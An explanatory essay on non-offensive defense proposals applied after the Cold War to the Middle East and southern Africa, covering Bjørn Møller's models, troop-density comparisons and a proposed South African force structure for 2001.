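# Non-offensive defense proposals outside Europe after the Cold War

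## What non-offensive defense is and how it reached other regions

Non-offensive defense (NOD) is a way of organizing a country's armed forces so that they can defeat an invasion but have little or no ability to invade another country. West German researchers worked out most of the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for the front line between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. After the Cold War, a small circle of European and American researchers tried to apply it to southern Africa, the Middle East and the Persian Gulf, the Korean peninsula and the new states of the former Soviet Union. They believed that hostile neighbors in those regions faced a trap much like the one the two blocs had faced.

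### The security dilemma and common security

The security dilemma is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Take two neighbors, A and B, neither of which wants a war. A's generals worry about an invasion and buy tanks to repel one. B's generals cannot be sure of A's motives, and the tanks could also be used to invade, so they buy tanks of their own. A's generals take this as proof that they were right to worry. After a few rounds, both countries have spent more money and each faces a stronger army next door. A political crisis makes the situation more dangerous, because if A mobilizes as a precaution, B's leaders may think an attack has begun and decide that their best chance is to strike first.

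In the preface to *Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East?* (Møller, Däniker and colleagues, 1998), Ioannis Stivachtis follows the scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Ken Booth in distinguishing two problems. Each government has to work out what the other's preparations are for, and then choose a response. A government that responds too strongly looks aggressive, but responding too weakly may invite attack.

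The Palme Commission, an international panel under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, argued in its 1982 report, *Common Security*, that a state is safe only if its rival is safe too. Between nuclear powers this was close to common sense, since neither could win a war and each was better off if the other did not fear a disarming first strike. Bjørn Møller, a Danish peace researcher who became the most prolific writer on non-offensive defense, read the principle narrowly, as requiring only that a state think at least two moves ahead about how its rival will react, not that it act altruistically or accept a world government. But in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning* (Møller 1996), he conceded that the premise of unwinnable war may never have held for countries outside the two nuclear blocs. He saw no obvious reason why China could not decisively defeat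 Vietnam, or Russia Estonia.

NOD applies common security to the design of armed forces. Suppose state A spends its next defense budget on anti-tank missiles, obstacles and infantry who train only on their own ground, and lets its tank fleet shrink. A becomes harder to invade and less able to invade others, so state B has no military reason to match the purchases. If B keeps building an invasion force anyway, A learns something about B's intentions, which Møller counted as a gain in itself. A can also mobilize early in a crisis, because B would be unlikely to mistake the preparations for an attack.

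### Two definitions

Møller, who also took credit for coining the term, defined NOD in an absolute and a relative form. In the absolute form it is a goal, a posture and strategy "possessing sufficient defensive whilst completely lacking offensive capabilities". In the relative form it is a process in which a state strengthens its defense while weakening its offense. The relative form matters more in practice because no country has ever matched the ideal, but a government can move toward or away from it by degrees.

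Other writers preferred other labels, such as "defensive defense", "non-provocative defense" and "confidence-building defense". Møller treated them all as synonyms. The writers did disagree about design. Some wanted a fixed web of light troops across the whole country, others wanted a border zone without tanks, and there were several more schemes.

### Whole forces, not single weapons

Møller argued that almost any weapon can serve both attack and defense, so he rejected outright the critics' frequent reading of NOD as a plan to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. An attacker needs anti-tank and air-defense weapons to protect what he has taken, and a defender needs some tanks to throw an invader out. Even a wall can help an aggressor by freeing troops for use elsewhere. In a chapter of a book he produced with colleagues, Møller cited scores that the US Army gave its weapons in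 1974 for attack and defense. Each type scored higher in one role but had some value in both: tanks scored 64 in attack and 55 in defense, anti-tank weapons 27 and 46, and artillery 72 and 85.

He also had a historical reason. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments tried to outlaw offensive weapons, but each tended to classify as offensive the weapons in which its opponents were ahead.

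The distinction therefore has to be drawn at the level of strategy and the force as a whole. An inspector would look at the proportion of heavy armored units, how far the supply system can carry them, and what the troops practice, since an army that never rehearses a breakthrough is unlikely to improvise one in wartime. Whether a force's reach is threatening depends on geography. Møller put the distance from Israel's frontier to its main population centers at under 50 kilometers and Russia's at around 1,000, so a force that could threaten Israel might not threaten Russia. It also depends on the opponent's strength. Vietnam could invade Cambodia with an army that posed no such threat to China.

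Møller used the international border as the dividing line between defensive and offensive strategy. Under NOD, a defender may counterattack, even fiercely, until the invader is back across the border. Brief pursuit beyond it is tolerable, but driving into the enemy's country to force a surrender or punish him is not. A few NOD writers had considered "counter-invasions" that would be launched only after an attack. Møller thought this unworkable because a neighbor could see that such a force was able to invade, but could not see that it would do so only in response to an attack.

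Non-offensive defense depends on outsiders being able to tell defensive forces from offensive ones, and two contributors to the same 1998 volume disagree about whether they can. Stivachtis writes that there is no reliable way to separate defensive preparations from offensive ones. Møller answers that informed experts looking at one region at one time will usually agree on the basic criteria. There is historical evidence for both views. An attempt to draw the distinction in 1932 collapsed into point-scoring, but in the talks that led to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the two blocs agreed on which categories of equipment mattered most for a large attack. By then, however, the Soviet leadership wanted the cuts, so the expert agreement may have been more a result of political will than a cause of it.

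### Mutual defensive superiority

Møller expressed the aim for a pair of rivals as two inequalities. Write D for a state's strength in defense and O for its strength in attack:

D(A) > O(B)

D(B) > O(A)

He used the term "mutual defensive superiority" for a condition in which each of two states has a defense stronger than the other's offense, so neither can gain by attacking.

Non-offensive defense differs from a balance of power. Suppose states A and B each score 100 in attack and 80 in defense. They are balanced, but whichever attacks first wins. If each instead scores 60 in attack and 90 in defense, they are still balanced, but neither can win by attacking first. Møller therefore distrusted arms talks that aimed at parity. A surprise attack may still succeed between equal forces, and a well-prepared defender can manage with less than parity. Non-offensive defense requires each state's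 defense to be stronger than the other's attack. This is possible with unequal forces, although a wide enough gap can put it out of reach for the weaker state.

Møller applied the formula to Greece and Turkey in *The Role of Arms Control and Defence Restructuring* (1998), where he described it as "pseudo-mathematical". The caution was fair, because there is no single scale for measuring D and O, and real rivals seldom have only each other to consider. Between 1991 and 1995 Turkey imported about $8.1 billion worth of major weapons and Greece about $5.8 billion, in 1990 prices. But Turkey also bordered Iraq, Iran and Syria, so a force adequate for all its borders could look excessive to Greece. Among other remedies, Møller suggested limits on amphibious ships and ground-attack aircraft, and a promise by NATO to help whichever of the two was attacked. The promise would add NATO's strength to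 the defender's side of each inequality.

All this assumes that a state can give up offense without weakening its defense. Møller thought that it generally could, "with allowance for possible exceptions". Troops who fight at home know the ground, have the population behind them and can store ammunition and dig in beforehand. They can also do without long-range transport and strike systems, which are among the most expensive things an army buys, and the savings can go into more defense. Møller also used the military planners' rule of thumb that a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough by a force three times as large, but he cautioned that it applies to single engagements, not campaigns, and fails where the attacker achieves surprise. Gustav Däniker, the Swiss contributor to the 1998 volume, drew on Switzerland's study of such strategies in the 1980s and judged them militarily unworkable,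 and increasingly so.

### How the idea left Europe

Møller mainly credits Horst Afheldt, a West German, with inventing NOD. In 1976 Afheldt proposed spreading small defensive units evenly across West Germany, so that they would neither threaten the Warsaw Pact nor offer it a target worth a first strike. The idea reached the international agenda only when the Soviet Union endorsed it in 1986 and 1987. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut and restructure Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. In *Beyond pleasant lunches*, the American analyst Charles Knight (2026) argues that the writings of Lutz Unterseher, a West German defense analyst, likely contributed to that decision. The CFE Treaty followed in 1990, with reductions in tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters. By then the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, and Europeans lost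 interest in NOD because the military problem it addressed had largely gone.

Meanwhile, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published *Nonoffensive Defense: A Global Perspective* in 1990. That December, the UN General Assembly (1990) adopted resolution 45/58 O, which invited governments to discuss "defensive security concepts and policies", especially within their own regions, and asked the Secretary-General for a study by government experts. The United Nations' *Defensive security concepts and policies* (1990) lists an unusual mix of sponsors for the draft: Australia, Austria, Byelorussia, Indonesia, Iran, Sweden and the Soviet Union. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1990) records 148 votes for the resolution, none against and five abstentions. A weaker text had received 131 votes and 19 abstentions a year earlier, according to the UN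 General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1989).

The vote was a modest success. The Assembly did not define "defensive security" or ask any government to change its armed forces, so a state could vote for the text and still buy any weapons it wanted.

In 1993 Møller founded the Global Non-Offensive Defence Network with support from the Ford Foundation, then the largest foundation in the United States. By his own account, the debate until then had been almost entirely European and North American, and the network was meant to "plant" the idea elsewhere and learn from local experts how it would have to change. Geoffrey Wiseman, a former Australian diplomat, ran Ford's Peace and Security program from 1992. He had written a master's thesis on non-provocative defense and was working on a doctorate on the same subject when the foundation recruited him. In the Wilson Center's *Interview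 with Geoffrey Wiseman* (2023), he recalled that alternative security concepts were the first of his three priorities, which shared a budget of a few million dollars a year. Many of his colleagues in philanthropy believed at the time that the nuclear question was heading toward a solution.

Two other groups supplied most of the detailed force designs. Unterseher chaired the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, which dates from 1980 and is known by its German initials, SAS. Its members included serving and retired soldiers, physicists, members of parliament and trade unionists. They came from the United States and eight Western European countries, and none came from the regions where the idea was now spreading. Its American partner was the Project on Defense Alternatives (PDA) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to PDA's *History*, Knight and Carl Conetta set it up in 1991 after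 working together on proposals for a less offensive NATO.

The circle of proponents was very small. PDA's publication list, *Confidence Building Defense*, lists Conetta, Knight and Unterseher on the Middle East study of February 1991, the report on the former Yugoslavia of March 1996 and the southern African report of July 1996. Møller belonged to SAS and sat on PDA's advisory board. In 1994 the two groups held seminars in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Belarus, but could not find a suitable host in Ukraine. Møller also edited the field's newsletter, *NOD & Conversion*, with Ford funding. According to the Project on Defense Alternatives' page on *NOD & Conversion*, the newsletter closed with its 51st issue when the funding ran out in December 1999. A few of the original authors have continued the work. Knight and Unterseher published a book on Korea in 2020, and PDA published Unterseher's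 book on Ukraine in English in 2024.

They were few, but they hoped for a great deal. Møller wanted to curb proliferation by making conventional forces strong enough in defense that states would feel no need for nuclear weapons. He did not expect NOD to settle any conflict by itself. In the Middle East, he wrote, the quarrels were political, and a change of military posture could at most remove obstacles for governments that already wanted peace. He leaned toward gradualism, in which one side makes a limited cut without conditions, invites its rival to respond in kind, and goes further if the rival does. He thought this might suit the two Koreas, and Asia more broadly, where there were few standing institutions for negotiating a treaty.

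In *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture*, Conetta (1995) outlined a still more ambitious goal, a world in which states everywhere restructured for defense, collective security arrangements covered the remaining imbalances, and a small global force stood ready to help victims of attack. Applied literally to the United States, he found, NOD would leave armed forces less than one-third of their Cold War size, without most of their ability to fight overseas. He argued against the United States doing this alone, because too many countries had built their own defenses around American power. He also acknowledged that some imbalances between neighbors are too great for any restructuring to offset.

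Interest also appeared in places that never received a full regional program. Japan's forces, limited to defense by the constitution, were already close to the NOD model, and Møller wanted them to stay that way. In Argentina, which like Brazil had recently given up its nuclear option, Gustavo Cáceres and Thomas Scheetz published a detailed proposal for a non-provocative national defense in 1995. India had the longest-standing following outside the West. The analyst Jasjit Singh had co-edited a book on non-provocative defense in New Delhi in 1989, and favored a "recessed" deterrent, meaning a nuclear capability that a country keeps in reserve without deploying weapons. Interviews in January 1996 gave Møller the impression that interest was growing in Pakistan as well, and he hoped that an arrangement including India, Pakistan and China might reduce the pressure for nuclear arms. Two years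 later, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pressed in 2023 on when things had stopped going well, Wiseman said he suspected that those tests had alerted people to the problem of proliferation, but he declined to name a turning point.

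## How European force designs were changed for other terrain

The West German designs suited a compact, densely populated country that had many good roads and expected an invasion from the east. In the 1998 volume with colleagues, Møller sorted the European designs into six models and asked which would suit Israel and its neighbors. He warned that moving a model unchanged into a new setting would produce absurd results. He meant the models as guidelines and left the actual planning to general staffs.

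### The web and the space it has to fill

A spider-and-web defense covers the whole territory with a fixed network of light forces, the web, and adds a smaller number of mobile armored units, the spiders. *Toward Defensive Restructuring in the Middle East* (Conetta, Knight and Unterseher, 1991) starts from this design, with a web three or four times as large as the mechanized part of the army. It also proposes limiting the range of most artillery to 50 kilometers and the combat radius of close-support aircraft to 300 kilometers.

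An invader would meet mines, obstacles and dispersed infantry from the border onward, and would come under artillery fire guided by sensors and small reconnaissance drones. He would find no large concentration of troops to destroy. As his columns thinned out, the spiders, mobile units such as tank battalions, would counterattack, drawing supplies and intelligence from the web around them. Because they rely on local depots and scouts, these units could move quickly inside their own country but would soon stall beyond the border.

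The range limits made more sense in Germany than around Israel. Møller noted that the Israeli, Syrian and Jordanian capitals all lie within 60 kilometers of a border. A gun with a 50-kilometer range could reach or nearly reach a rival's capital from near the border, and an aircraft with a 300-kilometer radius could bomb it from a base far behind the border.

The larger difficulty was finding enough soldiers. Planners use the force-to-space ratio, the number of troops or weapons per square kilometer to be defended. Conetta and colleagues compared Middle Eastern armies of about 1990, excluding most of their reserves, with the NATO forces stationed in West Germany and the Low Countries a few years earlier.

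| | Ground troops per sq km | Tanks per 1,000 sq km | Km of road per sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's central region | 2.46 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Israel | 4.95 | 200 | 0.21 |
| Syria | 1.9 | over 22 | 0.15 |
| Iraq | 1.1 | 12 | 0.06 |
| Jordan | 0.8 | 12 | 0.08 |
| Egypt | 0.4 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Only Israel and Syria came near European troop densities. The largest Arab armies could have defended one border almost as densely as NATO did, but they could seldom do so in peacetime because their governments saw threats on several distant borders and at home. They also had too few vehicles and roads to rush troops to whichever border came under attack. A surprise attack could therefore drive deep before meeting serious resistance, as Somalia's did in Ethiopia and Iraq's did in Iran. In Chad and the Western Sahara, where troops were even sparser, a front in the usual sense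 might never form.

Empty terrain also weakens an attacker as he moves farther from his base, because his supplies have to follow him over the same poor roads. Conetta and colleagues found that most wars in the region had followed this pattern, opening with a rush and then settling into a long stalemate in which the pauses grew longer and the fighting briefer. They also often involved armies that defended well despite being clumsy in attack. Iraq, for example, checked many Iranian counterattacks after its failed offensive of 1980, using trenches, minefields, dug-in tanks and spare firing positions for its guns.

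Cost favored the same approach. Egypt, Syria and Iraq had no truly advanced tanks, compared with 40 percent of West Germany's. Guided anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles, however, were cheap enough to buy in large numbers. Many armies also consisted of a capable core and a much weaker remainder, which fought best on the defensive. The orthodox remedy for thin defenses was a bigger and more mobile army, which a neighbor would have had good reason to fear. Conetta and colleagues proposed using the weaker troops for area defense and keeping the mobile force small.

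### Strongholds and border defenses

In a stronghold defense, an army too small to cover the whole country fortifies the approaches to the capital, the other large cities and any ground that favors the defender, and leaves the rest open. Members of the SAS group developed this version for countries with long borders and low force-to-space ratios, and the Saudi and Kuwaiti designs are based on it. Attackers can drive through the gaps, but fire from the strongholds pushes them into a few corridors where a modest mobile force can meet them. Most of the defending army sits in fixed positions, so it cannot follow its own mobile units abroad and hold the territory they take.

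The design needs depth, because the defender has to let the invader in before stopping him. Israel within its pre-1967 borders was too shallow for that and had few natural defense lines. Damascus lies so close to the frontier that a stronghold around it would amount to a border defense. Møller saw no need to defend large stretches of empty desert except where they contain oil or water, which is a large exception around the Persian Gulf and the Jordan valley.

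In a strictly defensive forward defense, an attacker meets the heaviest resistance within the first few kilometers of the border. The German writer Norbert Hannig proposed a "fire barrier", a strip that missiles and artillery would make impassable, and other versions use fortifications, ditches and minefields. Møller counted such a force as non-offensive even if it also had bombers and long-range missiles, provided it had no mobile ground troops able to seize territory. A neighbor within bombing range would probably disagree, and the position is hard to reconcile with Møller's own view, later in the same chapter, that aircraft are the best means of a conventional surprise attack and the weapons most in need of limits.

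Two battles of the 1973 war show how much a defensive line depends on the forces behind it. Israel's thinly manned Bar Lev line along the Suez Canal failed against a large surprise attack. On the Golan Heights, where Israel had placed its forces in depth and at a much higher density, one brigade held off a heavily reinforced Syrian division for four days. According to Conetta and colleagues, the commanders there knew every piece of high ground, had dug positions from which tanks could fire with only their turrets showing, and had worked out artillery ranges to local landmarks in advance.

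Morocco tried a barrier on a far larger scale in the Western Sahara. Its sand wall eventually ran for 1,750 kilometers, with sensors, minefields, small forts and mobile units behind it. Fighters of the Polisario Front, the territory's independence movement, broke through repeatedly, but the wall steered them into places where the army could find them quickly. It also cut them off from 90 percent of the population and from the main towns, ports and mines. The wall was a forward defense in design, but it helped Morocco consolidate its hold on the territory, so outsiders can infer little from a barrier about whether the state behind it accepts the existing borders.

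Fixed defenses of every kind are vulnerable to an enemy who controls the air. In 1982 Israeli forces drove 25,000 Syrians out of prepared positions in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in less than three days. The Syrians had 79 missile launchers and 200 radar-directed guns, but too few early-warning radars, and they left mobile launchers in one place for long periods. Conetta and colleagues blamed complacency. They doubted that the Syrians could have won in any case, but were certain that a better defense would have inflicted much heavier losses on the Israelis.

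### Missing links, empty zones and slower armies

Erwin Müller, another German researcher, suggested a cheaper option. An invasion requires several capabilities at once, so a state can keep a fairly ordinary army but leave out one of them, such as bridging equipment or air defenses that travel with the troops. The army could still defend its territory with tanks and artillery, but if it invaded another country, its tanks would be unable to cross wide rivers or would lack protection from enemy aircraft. Møller called this missing-link design an approach and counted it as half a model because it doesn't specify where the troops should be stationed or how they should fight.

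The capability that a force should lack, its "missing link", depends on the terrain. A lack of bridging equipment would have hampered a Soviet army crossing Germany but would matter little in open desert. Møller could not imagine Israel giving up its air force and thought its navy too minor to count, so he suggested that it give up the ability to protect troops operating beyond its borders against tanks. The Arab states might replace ground-attack aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles with anti-aircraft missiles. Their armies would also all need to lack the same capability, because Israel feared a coalition above all, and one Arab army could otherwise supply what another lacked. A state could also buy the missing equipment back, so the safety this design gives a neighbor depends on how long the purchase and training would take and whether the neighbor would notice.

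Under disengagement, both sides withdraw tanks and other heavy units from a border zone and defend it with infantry carrying anti-tank weapons. An invader has to move heavy units into the zone first, which gives the other side time to mobilize. This model had the best record in the Middle East. Israel had signed disengagement agreements with Egypt and Syria in 1974, and the Camp David accords of 1978 extended the idea in the Sinai. For the Golan, Møller wanted complete demilitarization with UN troops between the two armies, because both valued its heights and water, and either might race to seize the zone if it were left empty.

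A tank-free zone is useful only where an invader needs tanks. This was true in Europe, and the CFE Treaty's list of limited weapons reflected it. Møller pointed out that in other regions much lighter forces may be able to invade a neighbor, while poor roads and weak bridges may leave heavy forces stuck. A light column needs less fuel and can take tracks that would stop a tank, and it may meet no defenders where there are only a few soldiers for every hundred square kilometers. Møller quoted T. E. Lawrence, the British officer who fought alongside Arab irregulars in the First World War, on using the desert for railway raids by small parties that avoided the enemy's army. Polisario's fighters used similar tactics against Morocco. The web's infantry had no armor, which in Germany was proof that it could not attack, but a weak neighbor in a thinly defended region might still feel threatened by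 several thousand light infantry. Møller therefore wrote that the CFE categories might or might not suit other regions.

The last model is lower readiness, or "stepping down", in which the army keeps its weapons but needs longer to use them. A state can send most of its soldiers home as reservists or store ammunition apart from the guns. A state that has to call up its reserves first cannot launch a surprise attack, but an attacker who mobilizes openly would eventually face the defender's full army.

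Disengagement and lower readiness can both make a crisis worse. With the tanks in the rear and the reservists at home, a frightened government will want to bring both forward, which can set off the scare that NOD was meant to prevent. Møller concluded, though he admitted it was counterintuitive, that it may be safer to keep the units most capable of attack ready to fight near their battle positions, so that they need not move in a crisis. The plainly defensive units would be put on reserve instead, since nobody will be alarmed when they mobilize. But this is nearly the reverse of most disengagement plans, and it gives up the warning time that is their main benefit.

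### Which designs passed Møller's test

Møller set three criteria. A new posture should leave a state's rivals at least as secure as before. It should cost no more than the existing forces, and preferably less. And it should make war unlikely while allowing the state to defend itself without destroying itself. He applied these criteria to Israel, Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Iraq and a future Palestinian state, and answered only yes, no or uncertain, because he thought finer grades would suggest more precision than he had. In the summary below, "passes" means yes on all three criteria, including answers that he qualified.

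| Model | Israel | Egypt | Syria | Jordan | Palestine | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-and-web | Defense uncertain | Fails on cost | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stronghold | Fails on rivals and defense | Passes | Passes | Fails on rivals and defense | Fails on rivals and defense | Passes |
| Forward defense | Fails on rivals | Passes | Passes | Fails on cost and defense | Fails on all three | Fails on all three |
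| Missing link | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disengagement | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Lower readiness | Fails on defense | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

He also scored the states' existing offensive postures, and none passed. Israel had struck first in 1967 because it feared an Arab attack, and he thought it would probably do so again in similar circumstances, so these postures made everyone less safe. Every answer was a clear no except the one on cost for Israel, because nuclear weapons might give it more military power for its money.

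The three models that prescribe a particular kind of army all gave mixed results, and most of the failures were due to geography. Iraq could not afford to fortify all of its long borders, so it would have to choose which neighbor to defend against. Møller expected it to choose Iran or Turkey over Syria or Jordan. Palestine would lie between two stronger neighbors and have almost no money. Syria could defend Damascus from the border only if the Golan were demilitarized.

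Møller called forward defense imperative for Israel because the country had no depth to give up. Israel already had a good, cheaply fenced line along the Jordan River and the Golan, but it ran through land Israel had occupied in 1967, so it could not satisfy the criterion about rivals. Withdrawal would solve that problem but leave Israel with a worse line. Møller suggested replacing the lost high ground with fences, anti-tank mines, concrete obstacles, ditches and demolition charges on the few roads that tanks could use. Some enemy units would still get through, so Israel would also need mobile forces behind the border and new roads to move them along it. He conceded that these might cost too much.

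The two models that passed everywhere, the missing link and disengagement, did so partly because of how Møller defined them. He assumed that a state would choose a missing link that did not hurt its own defense, and said that the design met the third criterion "by definition". Finding such a link is the hard part, and his suggestions for Israel and the Arab states took up only a few sentences. Disengagement is an agreement about a border zone and does not settle what kind of army each side should keep behind it. More evidence supports its good marks, since Egypt and Israel had by then kept their agreement for two decades, but they had also made peace.

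Lower readiness failed only for Israel, probably because Israel already depended on reservists and was exposed to attack until they arrived. But Israel would gain the most if its neighbors lowered their own readiness. Møller's table cannot show this because it considers a change of posture by only one state at a time. Whether a state can defend itself depends on who attacks and with what. The table's limitation may explain its most surprising entry, in which a new Palestinian state with a spider-and-web defense passes the test for deterrence and defense despite having Israel next door.

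### Counting troops by the square kilometer

Møller estimated the manpower each Middle Eastern state would need by multiplying its area by the troop densities in the SAS design for West Germany, without accounting for the attacker. The SAS design called for 265,000 active soldiers to cover 248,580 square kilometers, or about 1.07 per square kilometer. With the reserves mobilized, the figure rose to 800,000, or about 3.2 per square kilometer. Møller then compared his estimates with the forces that existed in the mid-1990s. The troop numbers below are in thousands.

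| State | Area (sq km) | Actual active | Active by area | Actual mobilized | Mobilized by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 248,580 | 308 | 265 | 900 | 800 |
| Israel | 20,770 | 176 | 22 | 606 | 67 |
| Jordan | 91,880 | 101 | 98 | 136 | 296 |
| Syria | 185,180 | 408 | 197 | 808 | 596 |
| Iraq | 434,924 | 382 | 464 | 1,032 | 1,400 |
| Egypt | 1,001,449 | 430 | 1,068 | 734 | 3,223 |

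By this rule Egypt would need about 1,068,000 active soldiers, two and a half times as many as it had, while Israel would need only about 22,000, an eighth of its active force. Møller concluded that the numbers were not prohibitive for any state except perhaps Egypt, although by his figures Jordan would have to more than double its mobilized strength.

Møller called this "not a very realistic comparison" because it ignored terrain and where people lived. He expected that correcting for these would lower the numbers, since most of the region is desert. If only a tenth of Egypt needed covering, for example, the rule would require about 107,000 active soldiers, a quarter of the number Egypt already had. He also thought that the rulers in Damascus and Baghdad might not want to train and arm a large part of the population, and that a state that had to equip so many reservists might be able to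 afford only simple weapons.

None of these corrections accounts for the size of the enemy's forces. With 67,000 mobilized troops, Israel would be outnumbered twelve to one by Syria alone, and forty to one by Syria, Egypt, Jordan and Iraq together. Egypt, with 3.2 million, would have five defenders for every soldier Israel could mobilize. By the planners' three-to-one rule of thumb, Israel would instead need about 270,000 soldiers against Syria and about 900,000 against all four, which is more than it could mobilize. Egypt would need about 200,000 against Israel. These figures are only rough, but they reverse the ranking. Israel needs the larger army, despite being the smaller country, because it has to stop a larger force.

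Møller calculated that in a war with Syria alone, Israel would have three-quarters of Syria's manpower after mobilization and nearly nine-tenths as many tanks, but in a war with all four neighbors it would have less than a quarter of their manpower and just over a third as many tanks. He thought a joint attack very unlikely after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

The West German density was also a skewed standard because Møller compared the 265,000 with West Germany's own army and left out the American, British and other allied troops stationed there. Conetta and colleagues counted 2.46 NATO ground troops per square kilometer in the central region, more than twice the density that Møller applied to the Middle East. A state that copied the German design without such allies would therefore have less than half the troop density of NATO's defense.

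### Pooled forces

Purely defensive forces, however, make poor allies, because troops who can fight only from prepared positions at home cannot rescue a neighbor. An invader who has taken territory can also dig in and gain some of a defender's advantages, as Egypt did in 1973. Conetta and colleagues recount that the Egyptian troops who had crossed the Suez Canal dug in under a thick screen of anti-aircraft missiles, beat off reinforced Israeli counterattacks, and lost the upper hand only when they tried to push farther into the Sinai. Someone therefore has to be able to attack on the victim's behalf. Møller saw no safe middle level of offensive strength for a single state, since a force too weak to liberate a distant partner might still be strong enough to frighten a small neighbor.

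Møller proposed applying the missing-link idea to a group of states. Each would keep a complete defensive force for its own territory and contribute one part of an offensive force to a common pool. One might supply fighter-bombers, another aircraft carriers, and a third the transport and supply units. Together they could drive an invader out of a member's territory, but no member could invade another country alone. He sketched both regional task forces and a global one.

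For the near future, he expected the standing multinational part to number no more than tens of thousands. It could deploy early to a threatened border, mainly as a signal. Larger forces would stay under national command in peacetime and train for joint operations. He preferred that the UN command these operations, but thought a regional organization such as NATO, acting for the UN, was more realistic in the short run. He expected modest costs because each contingent would be small and the joint exercises could replace those of the old alliances. Former enemies would have to train together, which he hoped would build some trust.

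Because each member supplies only part of the pooled force, no member can invade a neighbor alone, but any member can block a rescue by withholding its part. If the state with the transport units stays at home, the bombers and tanks of the others are of little use. The same problem arises if that state is the aggressor. The members could guard against this by having two or three states supply each part, but each duplicate would make it easier for a few members to assemble a complete invasion force. A small state that gave up its own means of striking back would have to trust the whole group to act before an invader had dug in.

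Møller deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to such a system. The Middle East had no region-wide organization in which they could have negotiated one, and cooperation among the Arab states was weak. The closest thing to a first step he could cite was the formation of Egyptian and Syrian peacekeeping units after the Gulf War.

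## Southern Africa: asking the strongest state to give up its reach

In the early 1990s, South Africa could have invaded any of its neighbors and faced no threat of invasion from them. The German designs had assumed that each side had reason to fear the other. In southern Africa, the researchers had to ask the strongest state to give up its offensive forces first and mostly alone.

### One large army among small ones

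In *Building Confidence Into the Security of Southern Africa*, Conetta, Knight and Unterseher (1996) put South Africa's gross domestic product at four times that of all the other members of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) combined. SADC, the region's political and economic bloc, had twelve members at the time. South Africa also spent twice as much on defense as the rest together, which implies that its neighbors were devoting about twice as large a share of their income to defense. If South Africa had matched that share, it would have outspent them four to one.

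Under Møller's inequalities, a small state is secure when its defense is stronger than its neighbor's offense. Botswana or Mozambique could not have met that condition by buying more weapons, so their security depended on South Africa reducing its offensive strength.

The neighbors also remembered how South Africa had used that strength. Under apartheid, its armed forces followed a doctrine of "forward defense", which Knight and Conetta describe in *Key Issues in Current South African Defense Planning*, a July 1996 Project on Defense Alternatives memo. Under this doctrine, South Africa would fight any war on other countries' land to spare its own, and could destroy an enemy's airfield or port before the enemy moved. Knight and Conetta trace the occupation of Namibia and the interventions in Angola and Mozambique partly to this doctrine.

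Knight and Conetta thought forward defense worsened the security dilemma and so helped create the threats it guarded against. The doctrine was also expensive, because moving troops long distances through hostile country takes armored vehicles, fighters, transport aircraft, mobile air defenses and field hospitals. A government that pays for these may have too little left to defend its own territory if the forward battle goes wrong.

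After the 1994 election, the new South African National Defence Force (SANDF) merged the old army with the guerrilla forces that had fought it and the armies of the apartheid "homelands". Its leaders accepted a defensive strategy but, according to Knight and Conetta, resisted giving up many of the capabilities that went with the old strategy.

### PDA's force for 2001

In an appendix to their report, Conetta and colleagues set out a complete South African force for 2001. It would have 50,000 full-time members, including 10,000 civilians, and 120,000 part-time soldiers. They estimated this was about a third smaller than the force defense officials were planning. They assumed the army would no longer have to help the police on a large scale, as it was still doing in 1996.

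| Service | Full-time (civilians) | Part-time | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 35,000 (5,500) | 95,000 | 600 armored reconnaissance vehicles, 700 infantry fighting vehicles, 900 armored personnel carriers, 100 howitzers, 130 multiple rocket launchers |
| Air force | 7,500 (2,000) | 10,000 | 20 air-superiority fighters, 28 fighter-attack aircraft, 60 trainers, 10 maritime patrol aircraft, 40 transports, 140 helicopters |
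| Navy | 5,000 (1,500) | 5,000 | 3 large offshore patrol vessels, 3 missile patrol vessels, 6 mine-countermeasure craft, 2 replenishment ships |
| Medical service | 2,500 (1,000) | 10,000 | Mostly fixed facilities, with more use of civilian medicine |

The list includes no tanks, attack helicopters or submarines. Over five years the army would retire 250 tanks, the navy its three submarines and the air force 40 Mirage ground-attack fighters. The Rooivalk, a newly developed South African attack helicopter, would probably go into storage. Conetta and colleagues called it a "holdover from a discarded offense-oriented defense strategy" and argued that any threat serious enough to require it would leave time to train the crews. New purchases would be modest: 35 reconnaissance vehicles, 35 light helicopters, 10 howitzers, 20 fighters, 10 maritime patrol aircraft and the three offshore patrol vessels.

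The air force's first priority in 1996 was ground attack, to hit an enemy before he reached the border. Conetta and colleagues wanted it to control South African airspace instead, but its supersonic fighters were not equipped for that, and converting them or buying new ones would probably have cost too much. They therefore suggested buying used fighters, such as the French Mirage F-1C, the Swedish Viggen or the American F-16C, and building up two squadrons over ten years. They saw a particular advantage in Swedish aircraft, which can fly from rough, scattered airstrips and fit into small underground hangars. An air force that can disperse this way is harder to destroy on the ground, so it has less reason to strike first.

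On land, a German-style web would have needed too many infantry because much of the region is remote and thinly populated. The design relied instead on the range of artillery, with fewer infantry between the guns, and on light and medium cavalry to patrol the borders and reinforce threatened areas. A less obvious missing link was mobile medical support. South Africa had built its medical service to support expeditions far from home, and an army that depends on fixed hospitals will find a long campaign abroad much harder.

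The cavalry is the least convincing part of the design. South African columns drove deep into Angola in 1975 with Eland armored cars and no tanks, and the proposed force for 2001 would have kept some Elands along with the newer, more powerful Rooikat. Conetta and colleagues conceded that even a force designed for defense keeps considerable offensive ability at the tactical level, which may amount to a strategic threat to a much smaller neighbor.

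They expected the whole force to cost 7.5 billion rand a year, compared with 10.53 billion in 1995.

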